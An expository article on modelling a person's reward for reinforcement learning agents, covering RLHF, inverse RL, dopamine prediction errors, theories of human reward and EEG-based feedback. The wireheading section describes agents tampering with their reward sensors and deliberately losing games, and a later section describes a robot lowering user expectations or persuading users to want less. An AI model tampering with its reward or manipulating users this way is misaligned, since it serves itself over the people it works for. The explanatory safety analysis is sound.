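# Modelling a Person's Reward for Reinforcement Learning Agents and How Faithfully It Transfers

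## The path from a person's reward to an agent's objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, control robots and hold conversations. In a game, the reward is easy to supply because the score or final result can serve as the reward. An agent that works for a person needs a number that represents what that person finds rewarding, which nobody can measure directly. Engineers therefore build a model of it from evidence such as the person's choices, ratings, demonstrations of a task or brain recordings, and the agent learns to maximise the reward that the model predicts.

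The *underlying reward* is what the person finds rewarding or values, and what the agent ought to serve. Researchers dispute whether it is one definite quantity. The *learned reward* is the function that a learning method infers from data about the person. The agent optimises this function, including its errors.

### States, actions, return and value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number and moves to a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, explains that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a delivery robot, that would include whether it still has the parcel. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. A *reward function* assigns a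 number to each step the agent can take, and the *reward signal* is the stream of numbers the agent receives.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from its base to a user. Each step gives a reward of -1, and arrival adds 10. A shortcut takes one step, while the long way takes two and passes through a midpoint. The robot can also stay at its base for a reward of 0.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole course of behaviour. The shortcut has a return of −1 + 10 = 9, the long way has −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, and staying home has 0. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here is to take the shortcut.

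Many applications also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The return becomes R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. The delivery example has no discounting (γ = 1), which works because every trip ends. The choice of γ can still change what counts as good behaviour. With discounting, the long way is worth −1 + 9γ, so if γ is below 1/9, the robot does better to stay at home than to take it. Whoever sets γ is therefore assuming something about how much the user minds waiting.

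Reward and value are easy to confuse. The reward signal indicates what is good "in an immediate sense", whereas the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Introduction*). The first step of the long way has a reward of −1, which is worse than the 0 for staying put. But the midpoint has a value of 9, since one more step brings −1 + 10, so the first step is worth −1 + 9 = 8. If someone closed the shortcut, a robot that compared only immediate rewards would never leave the base. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing from there. With the best continuation, the Q-values at the base are 9 for the shortcut, 8 for the long way and 0 for staying put. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" often means a moral principle in writing on alignment, and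 that papers do not always keep the two senses apart.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they want achieved and to leave the means to the agent. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even if it loses the game as a result. To follow this advice, a designer must be able to state the goal as a number, which is simple for chess but not for "scramble an egg the way I like it".

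### From the person to the policy

When nobody can write down the reward function, a method has to get from the person's underlying reward to a policy in stages. It first collects evidence about the underlying reward, and the kind of evidence it collects is called the *feedback channel*. In the delivery case, the user might compare pairs of routes, carry a parcel while the robot watches, or press a button when pleased. To infer the reward from this evidence, the method needs a *human model*, which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour follows from the underlying reward. Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains that every method needs one because reward functions are not directly observable in any type of data. The method combines the evidence with the human model to produce a learned reward, and an optimisation procedure turns that reward into a policy.

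*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known system that contains all of these stages. It trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the score. The feedback channel was a comparison between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched the clips and picked the better one, typically within 3 to 5 seconds. In the human model, the chance of picking a clip grows exponentially with the total reward in it. The model also included a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Neural networks fitted a reward function to these answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm optimised it.

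The stages ran at the same time, each supplying the next, so new behaviour kept producing new clips to judge. Christiano and colleagues report that gathering feedback during training also stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

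The human model matters even when the feedback is just a "good" button. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) studied trainers who watch an agent and send it approval or disapproval. They argue that such a trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, so the feedback is closer to a value than to a reward. Their agent therefore picks the action with the highest predicted approval, without adding up future approval. In the delivery example, a user may well press "good" when the robot reaches the midpoint, because the parcel is on its way. A robot that treated this as a reward and added it to the 10 for arrival would count the arrival twice.

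### A short history

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and noted a key difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to learn skills from an expert. Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, but Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER, needed only a trainer who can judge it. Christiano and colleagues replaced the trainer's scores with comparisons and moved to deep neural networks. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now the predominant method for aligning large language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse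 reinforcement learning, a close relative, and attributes this mainly to the engineering path by which RLHF developed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) also covers newer methods that skip the separate reward model, and others that take their feedback from other AI systems or from automatic checks of correctness. Some recent work returns to learning from demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that fits one reward function to demonstrations and comparisons together, and Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned a reward from demonstrations alone, using eight measured features of each response. When they trained a small language model on this reward after ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, its win rate against the original model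 rose from 79.0% to 85.8%, as judged by another language model.

### The reward a person assigns and the signal an agent receives

So far we have assumed that the reward reaches the agent intact. Sutton and Barto adopt this as a convention by placing the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent can't change it at will. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) drops this convention. In its model, the agent works for a principal, a person or judge with a true utility function u\*. The principal looks at the state *s* and assigns it an inner reward ř = u\*(s). The agent never sees ř and instead receives an observed reward r = d(ř), where the function *d* describes how the agent's sensors, in their current condition, transform ř.

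In chess, the judge assigns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an agent with working sensors receives exactly that reward. A sufficiently capable agent could alter its sensors to always read 1, so that it receives the same reward whether it wins or loses. This is called *wireheading*. In a toy model with 20 states, Everitt and Hutter's ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which its sensors showed the maximum reward. The delivery robot could do something similar if its reward of 10 comes from a sensor at the user's door that it can trip without bringing the parcel.

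Everitt and Hutter show that treating the signal only as evidence about the person's utility function does not make an agent safe. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to the (correct) hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. It can hold a neutral position, worth 0 under both hypotheses, or lose on purpose with its sensors fixed at 1. A reading of 1 after a loss fits only the second hypothesis, so the agent would come to believe that losing is good and count the lost game as worth 1. It therefore chooses to lose. Their remedy permits only actions after which the agent's forecast of its sensor readings agrees with its current beliefs about the utility function. They prove that this removes the incentive to wirehead, though only for an agent that acts once, and they leave open how to specify suitable beliefs robustly. Inverse reinforcement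 learning fits the same scheme, with the person's actions in place of the reward numbers, and has the same weakness.

The model assumes that the principal sees the whole state and assigns it the correct reward. Real people overlook and misjudge things, so their feedback can differ from the underlying reward even before any sensor is involved.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

A learned reward can match the underlying reward in three senses. It may be the *same function*, assigning the same number to every step. It may give the *same ranking*, putting any two policies in the same order of expected return. Or it may give the *same result*, meaning that the best policy under the learned reward is also best under the underlying one. Identical functions give identical rankings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that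 reward functions with the same ranking also share their best policies, but that sharing best policies does not guarantee the same ranking. Variations on the delivery example, all with the same three routes, show the differences.

| Reward function | Shortcut | Long way | Home | Same ranking? | Same best route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying reward: step −1, arrival +10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | – | – |
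| Everything doubled: step −2, arrival +20 | 18 | 16 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Steps too costly: step −6, arrival +10 | 4 | −2 | 0 | no | yes |
| Steps far too costly: step −11, arrival +10 | −1 | −12 | 0 | no | no |

Whether two reward functions are identical is a poor test for most purposes, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the robot does. Skalse's agenda adds that the numerical distance between two reward functions can also mislead, because they can rank every pair of policies the same way and be arbitrarily far apart, or disagree on every pair and be arbitrarily close. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies.

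Because policies can be random, two rewards that rank all policies the same way must agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between the routes as well as their order. If a learned reward agrees with the user's except for an extra penalty of 7 at the midpoint, the shortcut, the long way and staying home return 9, 1 and 0, and their order is unchanged. But a policy that tosses a coin between the shortcut and staying home has an expected return of 4.5, which is below the long way under the user's reward (8) and above it under the learned reward (1). Knox and Stone set a more modest target for TAMER, that the learned function should order the actions available in each state as the trainer would.

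How faithful an inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate observe that finding the true preferences matters a great deal if the goal is to learn what a demonstrator wants, but need not matter if the goal is only to copy their behaviour. Abbeel and Ng accepted an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function, because its policy performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown function.

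Results also vary in how good they are, which is usually measured by *regret*, the underlying reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. With a penalty of 11 for steps, the robot stays home and the user's regret is 9. With a penalty of 6, it takes the shortcut and the regret is 0, despite the wrong ranking. But if someone closes the shortcut, the same robot stays home and the regret is 8, the reward that the long way would have earned.

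## What in a person plays the part of a reward signal

Researchers disagree about what the reward itself would be in a person. The activity of some brain cells is an obvious candidate because it closely resembles a quantity in reinforcement learning algorithms, but that quantity is the error in predicting reward.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Temporal-difference learning is a method of learning the values of states from experience. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. When it moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it computes a *prediction error*

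δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then changes its estimate to V(s) + αδ, where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The first two terms are what the step turned out to be worth, and the last is what the learner expected.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the update with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. Suppose that α is 1/2, that there is no discounting and that all estimates start at 0. The first piece of cheese is a complete surprise, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the value of the sound rises to 0.5. The second time, δ is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many repetitions the sound has a value of about 1, and the cheese produces almost no error even though its reward is still 1. The sound now produces an error instead, because when it comes without warning the mouse goes from expecting nothing to a state with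 a value of 1, so δ is 1. If the cheese then fails to arrive, δ is −1.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow this pattern closely. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that 75–80% of them respond to unpredicted food or liquid with a short burst of activity that starts within a tenth of a second. They do not respond to a fully predicted reward, and their firing falls below its usual 3 to 5 impulses per second when a reward is worse than predicted. Most also respond to stimuli that predict reward, such as the mouse's sound. Neuroscientists interpret dopamine as a prediction error because neurons that signalled reward itself would respond as strongly to an expected drink as to an unexpected one.

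There is also causal evidence, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces back to a 1960s experiment on rats. A rat that has fully learned that one cue predicts food learns nothing about a second cue presented with the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Steinberg and colleagues later used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons in the same kind of setup, and the rats did learn about the second cue, so an artificial burst of dopamine was enough to replace the missing surprise.

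The dopamine signal follows the animal's own valuation of a reward more than the reward's physical size. Schultz reports that monkeys chose as if a reward lost 25%, 50% and 75% of its value when it came after 4, 8 and 16 seconds instead of 2, and that dopamine responses to the stimuli predicting the reward also fell with delay. A hyperbolic curve fit the decline better than an exponential one, so the usual discount factor γ^t simplifies how these animals value delayed rewards.

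The prediction-error account does not explain everything dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons with different activity patterns. They also describe dopamine responses to a switch between two rewards of similar size, where the error in value should be close to zero. Some of these findings fit an extended model with several value functions in parallel. Others, such as dopamine's role in learning without reward, seem to them incompatible with a signal that carries only value. They expect the field either to improve the framework significantly or to abandon it.

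Even on the standard account, a dopamine reading would be the wrong reward to give an agent. Rearranging the formula gives r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′), so an engineer could recover the reward only by also knowing what the person expected before and after the event. Brain recordings are also hard to decode. Asking people how they feel may not avoid the problem. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites a gambling study in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted people's well-being from moment to moment.

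### Innate signals

The formula for δ contains *r* but doesn't specify where *r* comes from. In a video game, the program supplies it. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals receive no such signal from outside. An animal tastes an apple through its ordinary senses and has to work out for itself what the taste is worth. They call this the "reward paradox". De Font-Reaulx adds that people expect reward to be both simple enough to serve as an innate teaching signal and what a person is ultimately trying to achieve.

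On one view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, evolution built the reward function. Certain stimuli, such as high-calorie food, sexual activity and bodily harm, trigger reward signals from birth, and everything else, including a $20 bill, gets its value by predicting them. *Reward Function Design* describes a broader version, in which the innate function covers pain, eating when hungry and various social drives. In this version, a person can receive a reward just by thinking, for instance when they realise that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment.

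The innate view explains well how reward can teach, since it provides a stable number tied to identifiable events. It has more difficulty explaining what people are trying to achieve. If reward is the innate signal and people maximise reward, then science and love are only means to more of that signal. Philosophers have long objected to the same reductionism in the theory that people seek only pleasure. The best possible life would also be spent pressing a button that triggers the signal directly. De Font-Reaulx observes that people regard behaviour of this kind, such as compulsive scrolling, as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

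A defender can reply that a learner need not want its own reward signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues this for artificial agents, in which reward strengthens some habits of thought over others without becoming what the trained agent values. *Reward Function Design* gives the human example of the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would score the drug as good, but the values they have learned so far count against it and decide what they do. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

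I think this reply succeeds as psychology.

If people's learned values can rightly overrule their innate reward, the innate reward is no longer a record of what they are trying to achieve, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a person's values from it.

### Would a life of high innate reward be a good one?

An innate reward function might still be worth serving, even if people do not consciously pursue it. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, notes that people value things through their desires and preferences as well as through any reward function they have, so anyone building an AI to learn human values must choose which of these to target. He proposes that a set of values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. He checks this against goods that philosophers commonly accept, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge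 and achievement.

Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. Food and some social interactions have positive value and injury has negative value, while people have to learn to value books or a specific friendship. He sees some reason for optimism because the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that their other values develop from it and depend on circumstances. If high social reward requires real friendships, then a high-reward life would contain good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing, but they may also be present, since some psychologists and computer scientists hold that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

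His first reason for pessimism concerns the boundary between agent and environment. In the standard theory, the agent receives reward as an input, but an organism generates its reward signals internally from what it perceives. If the "agent" is then only a part of the mind that receives those signals, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. The relationship between pleasure and reward is also uncertain. If pleasure is reward, a life of simulated pleasures would have very high reward, but many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Finally, people may have no single reward function, because the brain seems to learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions.

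The optimistic case depends heavily on the assumption about friendship. A reward function that responds to stimuli may respond just as well to a convincing imitation of a friend, and an agent that optimises it would have a strong incentive to test whether imitations work. Butlin's test therefore supports using innate reward as a rough guide to a good life in ordinary circumstances, but gives much less support to maximising it.

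### Acquired goals

Juechems and Summerfield look for the source of reward in a person's goals. They build on an old theory of hunger and thirst, in which an animal has a desired internal state, or *setpoint*, and acts to get closer to it. An action's reward is then how much closer it brings the animal to the setpoint.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its distance from the setpoint is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76, and one unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53, so the animal prefers water. Once it has drunk enough, another unit takes it past the setpoint and the reward becomes negative. It is hard to see in a standard experiment that the reward depends on the animal's state, because a thirsty monkey works only for liquid and the session ends when it has had enough. The reward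 therefore looks like a fixed property of the liquid.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn further setpoints, such as for financial stability, moral worth and professional status. This would explain why people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when completion is the only apparent reward. It also accounts more naturally than a standard model for a committed vegetarian, who places little value on a hamburger even when hungry. A standard model can treat hunger as part of the environment, but a moral conviction is harder to treat that way.

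Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people turn an arbitrary goal into something they can learn from. In blocks of 72 trials, participants had to discover which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In the others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled "goal" at the start of the trial, and a wrong answer produced a "nongoal" image.

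The first experiment varied the number of goal and nongoal pairs in a block from one to four. Among the 54 participants analysed, learning was worse with a single goal image than with points (t(53) = 3.74, p = 0.001), and it declined further as the number of pairs rose (p < 0.001). Participants recognised the desirable outcome about equally well across these conditions, so simple failure to identify the goal does not explain the decline. Molinaro and Collins propose that holding a goal in working memory uses capacity that learning needs. With practice, people can replace the goal with a short rule, such as "all goal images are purple", and apply it automatically, which the researchers call *reward function compression*.

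The second experiment tested that idea on 51 participants, using figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In compressible blocks, participants could tell goals from nongoals by one feature, while in incompressible blocks they needed all three. Participants learned better in the compressible blocks (t(50) = 3.31, p = 0.002). Repetition alone cannot explain this, because the number of goal images and how often each appeared were the same in both. Participants who reacted faster to a desirable outcome in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition, as expected if automatic evaluation frees capacity for learning.

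Molinaro and Collins connect this to "value capture", in which people drift towards a simple metric at the expense of the richer values it was meant to represent. Their experiments give a reason to expect simplification, since a shorter rule makes learning easier, but they do not show a loss of richer values. The one-feature rule in the compressible blocks was exactly right, the experimenters set the goals, and whether a cruder rule would lead people to misjudge new outcomes remains untested.

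The main objection to the goal-based view is a regress. People acquire many of their goals, presumably by learning, and learning needs some measure of success. If that measure is another acquired goal, its origin needs explaining too. De Font-Reaulx also doubts that proving a mathematical conjecture and eating calories could fill the same role in a learning system. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the metric by which it measures success. For example, eating an ice cream can be the state pursued, while a biological signal is the metric. If acquired goals are only states that people pursue, the regress disappears, but then the goals are no longer the reward.

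Gershman proposes a way for an agent to choose its own goals. Each goal defines a reward of 1 for reaching a particular state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent picks the goal with the highest expected sum of discounted prediction errors. In that sum every later estimate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave

U = V − V̂,

the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's current estimate of it. A goal worth 0.9 that the agent already estimates at 0.9 scores 0. A goal worth 0.6 that it estimates at 0.2 scores 0.4, so the agent chooses that one. This fits the fact that a maze loses its interest once someone has solved it. It also discourages self-deception, because an agent that declared everything rewarding would soon expect those rewards and have no positive errors left. The regress now ends, but it ends in a rule for choosing goals that the agent did not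 acquire as one more goal. A goal-based account probably needs something innate at the top after all, although it can be far more abstract than food or pain.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal separates the two roles of reward. People learn from the innate signal, but they try to achieve a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*. The signal is evidence about basic value, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away a tree is. The mind uses retinal signals to judge the distance, but the judgement is about the tree rather than the signals.

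In the formal version, a parameter θ, which the agent cannot observe, fixes the basic value of every step. After each step the agent receives a signal whose probability depends on θ, and it revises its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. The ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the signal is the same as the quantity to be maximised. In the general case, temporal-difference learning still works if the signal equals basic value on average at each step, at least when the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state. It fails if the signal is systematically biased. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar, so that more experience will not correct its values.

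This view avoids several earlier difficulties. Basic value stays fixed while beliefs about it change, so there is no regress of goals. Reasoning can change what people want without new reward, as when someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. The view also makes it unsurprising that people do not fully know their own reward. And a person has no reason to trigger the signal artificially, since that would only create misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

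De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, but this holds only if the agent recognises which signals it has manufactured and discounts them. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent also treated its signal as evidence, yet it chose to wirehead because it took the reading at face value.

De Font-Reaulx argues that basic value is something definite, a quantity defined by its role in the mind, where it regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He says this definition does not commit him to objective values in the world. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. A psychologist could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's value estimates accurate as a separate question.

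The answer is adequate for explaining Kurt's behaviour, but building an agent to serve him requires settling that further question. The convergence results assume a true θ for the estimates to approach, and the sugar example assumes that healthy eating is the agent's basic value. If no fact fixes θ for Kurt, his signals are not evidence of anything, and an assistant could not be right or wrong about what he values. Aronowitz raises a related doubt about the whole search in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, arguing that neither the expected value of actions nor the intrinsic reward of outcomes fully accounts for where a person's values lie.

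### Do brains compute values at all?

All three views assume that the brain uses a number for how good things are. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that in many choices it may not. They doubt that the brain normally values things like an apple, an hour of free time and a car on a single scale, or "common currency", though they accept that it can when it needs to.

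Part of their case is that people can choose without giving each option a total score. Someone looking for a flat, for example, can compare all the options on price and then on area. Such rules account for many observed choices, including circular ones (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no single scale could produce. People also give inconsistent answers when asked about their preferences in different ways, which suggests to some psychologists that people construct preferences when asked.

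The evidence from neurons can also be read in more than one way. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that researchers often associate with value, neurons responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. That looks more like a preference between two options than a value on a fixed scale, although some later studies found more stable responses. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce a pattern similar to that of one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this.

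As an alternative, Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns policies directly. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens successful actions may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves optimally, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment that found a similar pattern in people. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. They then tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones, as if they had learned which option to favour in each pair rather than what each option was worth.

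Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that a policy learner still needs values in order to learn. The standard rule for improving a policy π directly is

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)],

where J is the expected return and the right-hand side is an average over the states and actions that occur. It means that the learner should make an action more likely in proportion to its value Q. Immediate reward cannot replace Q in general, for the same reason that a delivery robot comparing only immediate rewards would never set out on the long way. Many laboratory tasks hide the difference because each choice ends with its reward, which makes reward and value the same. A policy learner may estimate Q from the rewards of a single episode and then discard the estimate, but it has still used one. Fox and Loewenstein would therefore move the debate to whether animals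 and people pursue the standard objective of expected, discounted reward in the first place.

The reply shows that a theory can drop stored action values and still contain value. Much of Hayden and Niv's argument still stands, because they were mainly concerned with a stable, common scale for the worth of individual things, and they accept that adding up rewards requires some scale of this kind. Their juice example also remains a practical problem, because if the brain discards its estimates after learning, later choices and recordings would not reveal how much better one option was than another.

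### An agent that copies the signal

Suppose the delivery robot could read its user's dopamine signal perfectly and used it as its own reward. It would receive almost no reward for a parcel that arrives on time every day, because the user expects it. By Gershman's sum, its return would be roughly the value of its service minus the value the user expected. The robot could increase its return by improving the service or by keeping the user's expectations low.

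If the robot used the user's innate reward signal, the user's expectations would no longer affect the reward, and the robot would respond sensibly to hunger and pain. But it would treat the user's projects as means to food, comfort and approval. It would also count an addictive drug as a benefit even while the user refused it, and direct brain stimulation as a greater benefit.

On the goal-based view, a copy of a user's reward signal is accurate only for the user's current state and goals. A robot that learned its reward from a thirsty user would keep bringing water after the user had drunk enough. Even if the copy were continuously updated, the robot could reduce the user's distance from a goal by persuading the user to want less. And if the user has reduced "being healthy" to a daily step count, the robot will maximise steps rather than health.

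If de Font-Reaulx is right, copying the signal is a mistake in principle, because the robot would copy the user's illusions along with their evidence. It should instead estimate basic value and also give weight to the user's reflection, so that the calorie label counts alongside the taste of the donut. To do that, it must know where the signal misleads, and it cannot learn this from the signal alone. Similarly, behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

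If Hayden and Niv are right about most choices, the robot often has no value signal to copy. It could still imitate what the user does, and an engineer could fit a reward function to the user's choices. But the engineer would set the scale of that function, and the user might have no existing preference for it to predict in a choice they had never faced.

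## Reading evaluations from the brain and the face

Without surgery, researchers can record voltages on the scalp, blood flow near the surface of the brain and movements of the face. These signals do not measure dopamine directly and are not the reward itself, but they may all change when a person sees an agent do something well or badly. Their advantage is that the person does not have to press a button or rate anything. Brain signals could also be used with people who cannot move or speak.

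### From a watched action to a number

In each system in this section, a person watches an agent while a device records the person's reaction. A *decoder*, usually a neural network trained on earlier recordings, turns the new recording into an evaluation such as "error" or "no error". The learning algorithm then uses that evaluation.

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, carried out all four steps live with seven people. Each person watched a simulated wheeled robot navigate past obstacles to a goal. For the first 20 minutes the robot moved at random, one action every 1.5 seconds, giving about 600 training examples for the decoder. A shortest-path algorithm labelled each action correct or incorrect. In a later 25-minute session, the decoder judged about 1,000 new actions from the person's brain activity, and a small network learned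 to predict which actions the decoder would judge favourably.

The robot then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. It learned little from this reward alone, because a robot exploring at random rarely finds the goal. Akinola and colleagues therefore let the policy learned from brain signals control most of the early episodes and phased it out as training went on. This worked for the five people whose decoders were right 60–67% of the time, but failed for the two whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time.

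A decoder that is wrong a third of the time can help here because it only influences where the robot explores. Neither its mistakes nor the person's wishes change the objective, so someone who wanted the robot to keep well away from the furniture would have ended up with the same objective as everyone else.

### Error-related potentials

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages with electrodes on the scalp. An *error-related potential* is a pattern in these voltages that appears involuntarily when a person notices an error. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, write that when people make a mistake in a choice task, the voltage dips after about 80 milliseconds, then rises by a larger amount between 200 and 500 milliseconds. A similar pattern appears when a person notices someone else's mistake, and *Error-Related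 Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* cites an experiment in which the dip came at 252 milliseconds. EEG is therefore fast enough to link a reaction to a single action if the robot pauses briefly between actions.

The signal is weak, however, and a decoder has to recognise it from a single occurrence. In the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. The signal also shrank when participants had to do difficult mental arithmetic at the same time, and when they became bored in the second half of a maze task. A robot that treats a missing error signal as approval would therefore record more approval from a bored or busy user.

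Most of these decoders detect only whether an error occurred, not what was wrong or how bad it was. Even that output is ambiguous because, as *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* notes, error-related potentials also follow unexpected events. For example, a user may be both surprised and pleased if a delivery robot arrives ten minutes early.

A brain signal can be useful for training an agent even when it is far from a measure of approval. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used the P3, a voltage peak that occurs 300–500 milliseconds after a surprising event and also grows with mental effort. They recorded 20 people in a driving simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They then trained a neural network to predict from images of the road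 whether a strong P3 would follow, which it did with 82% accuracy. Using these predictions, the driving agent could train without anyone wearing electrodes. Its reward included a penalty of 100 for collisions and another penalty for scenes with a high predicted P3.

In the braking task, this agent had a driving score of 79 ± 31 out of 100. An agent whose reward came from 2,000 human comparisons of video clips scored 66 ± 39, and one with no human signal scored 16 ± 19. The P3 penalty probably helps because surprise and effort often accompany danger on the road. But the penalty would also apply at a busy junction that the passenger needs to cross, however well the car handled it.

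### EEG as part of the reward

Two studies from Korea University added decoded EEG directly to a robot's reward. Both trained a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles. The decoder estimated *p*, the probability that an observer would perceive the latest action as an error.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, added a reward based on 1 − p. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 ± 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded in that phase, while one with a hand-designed reward for staying near an ideal path succeeded in 54 ± 45%.

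Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used 0.5 − p instead, so that an undecided decoder adds nothing. They multiplied this term by a weight and compared five settings:

| Weight of the EEG term | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
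| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The best weight raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, only a third of the spread at that weight. Among the small to moderate weights, the table shows fewer collisions only at 0.3, where the difference is tiny, although Kim and colleagues conclude that such weights consistently reduced collisions. They suggest that success fell at 0.5 because the noisy signal made the arm too cautious. The formula may also have contributed. When the decoder is certain that nothing is wrong, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the reward at every step, so the arm can collect reward for inoffensive movements without finishing the task.

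The right weight is also hard to predict. The study that used 1 − p tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the highest returns.

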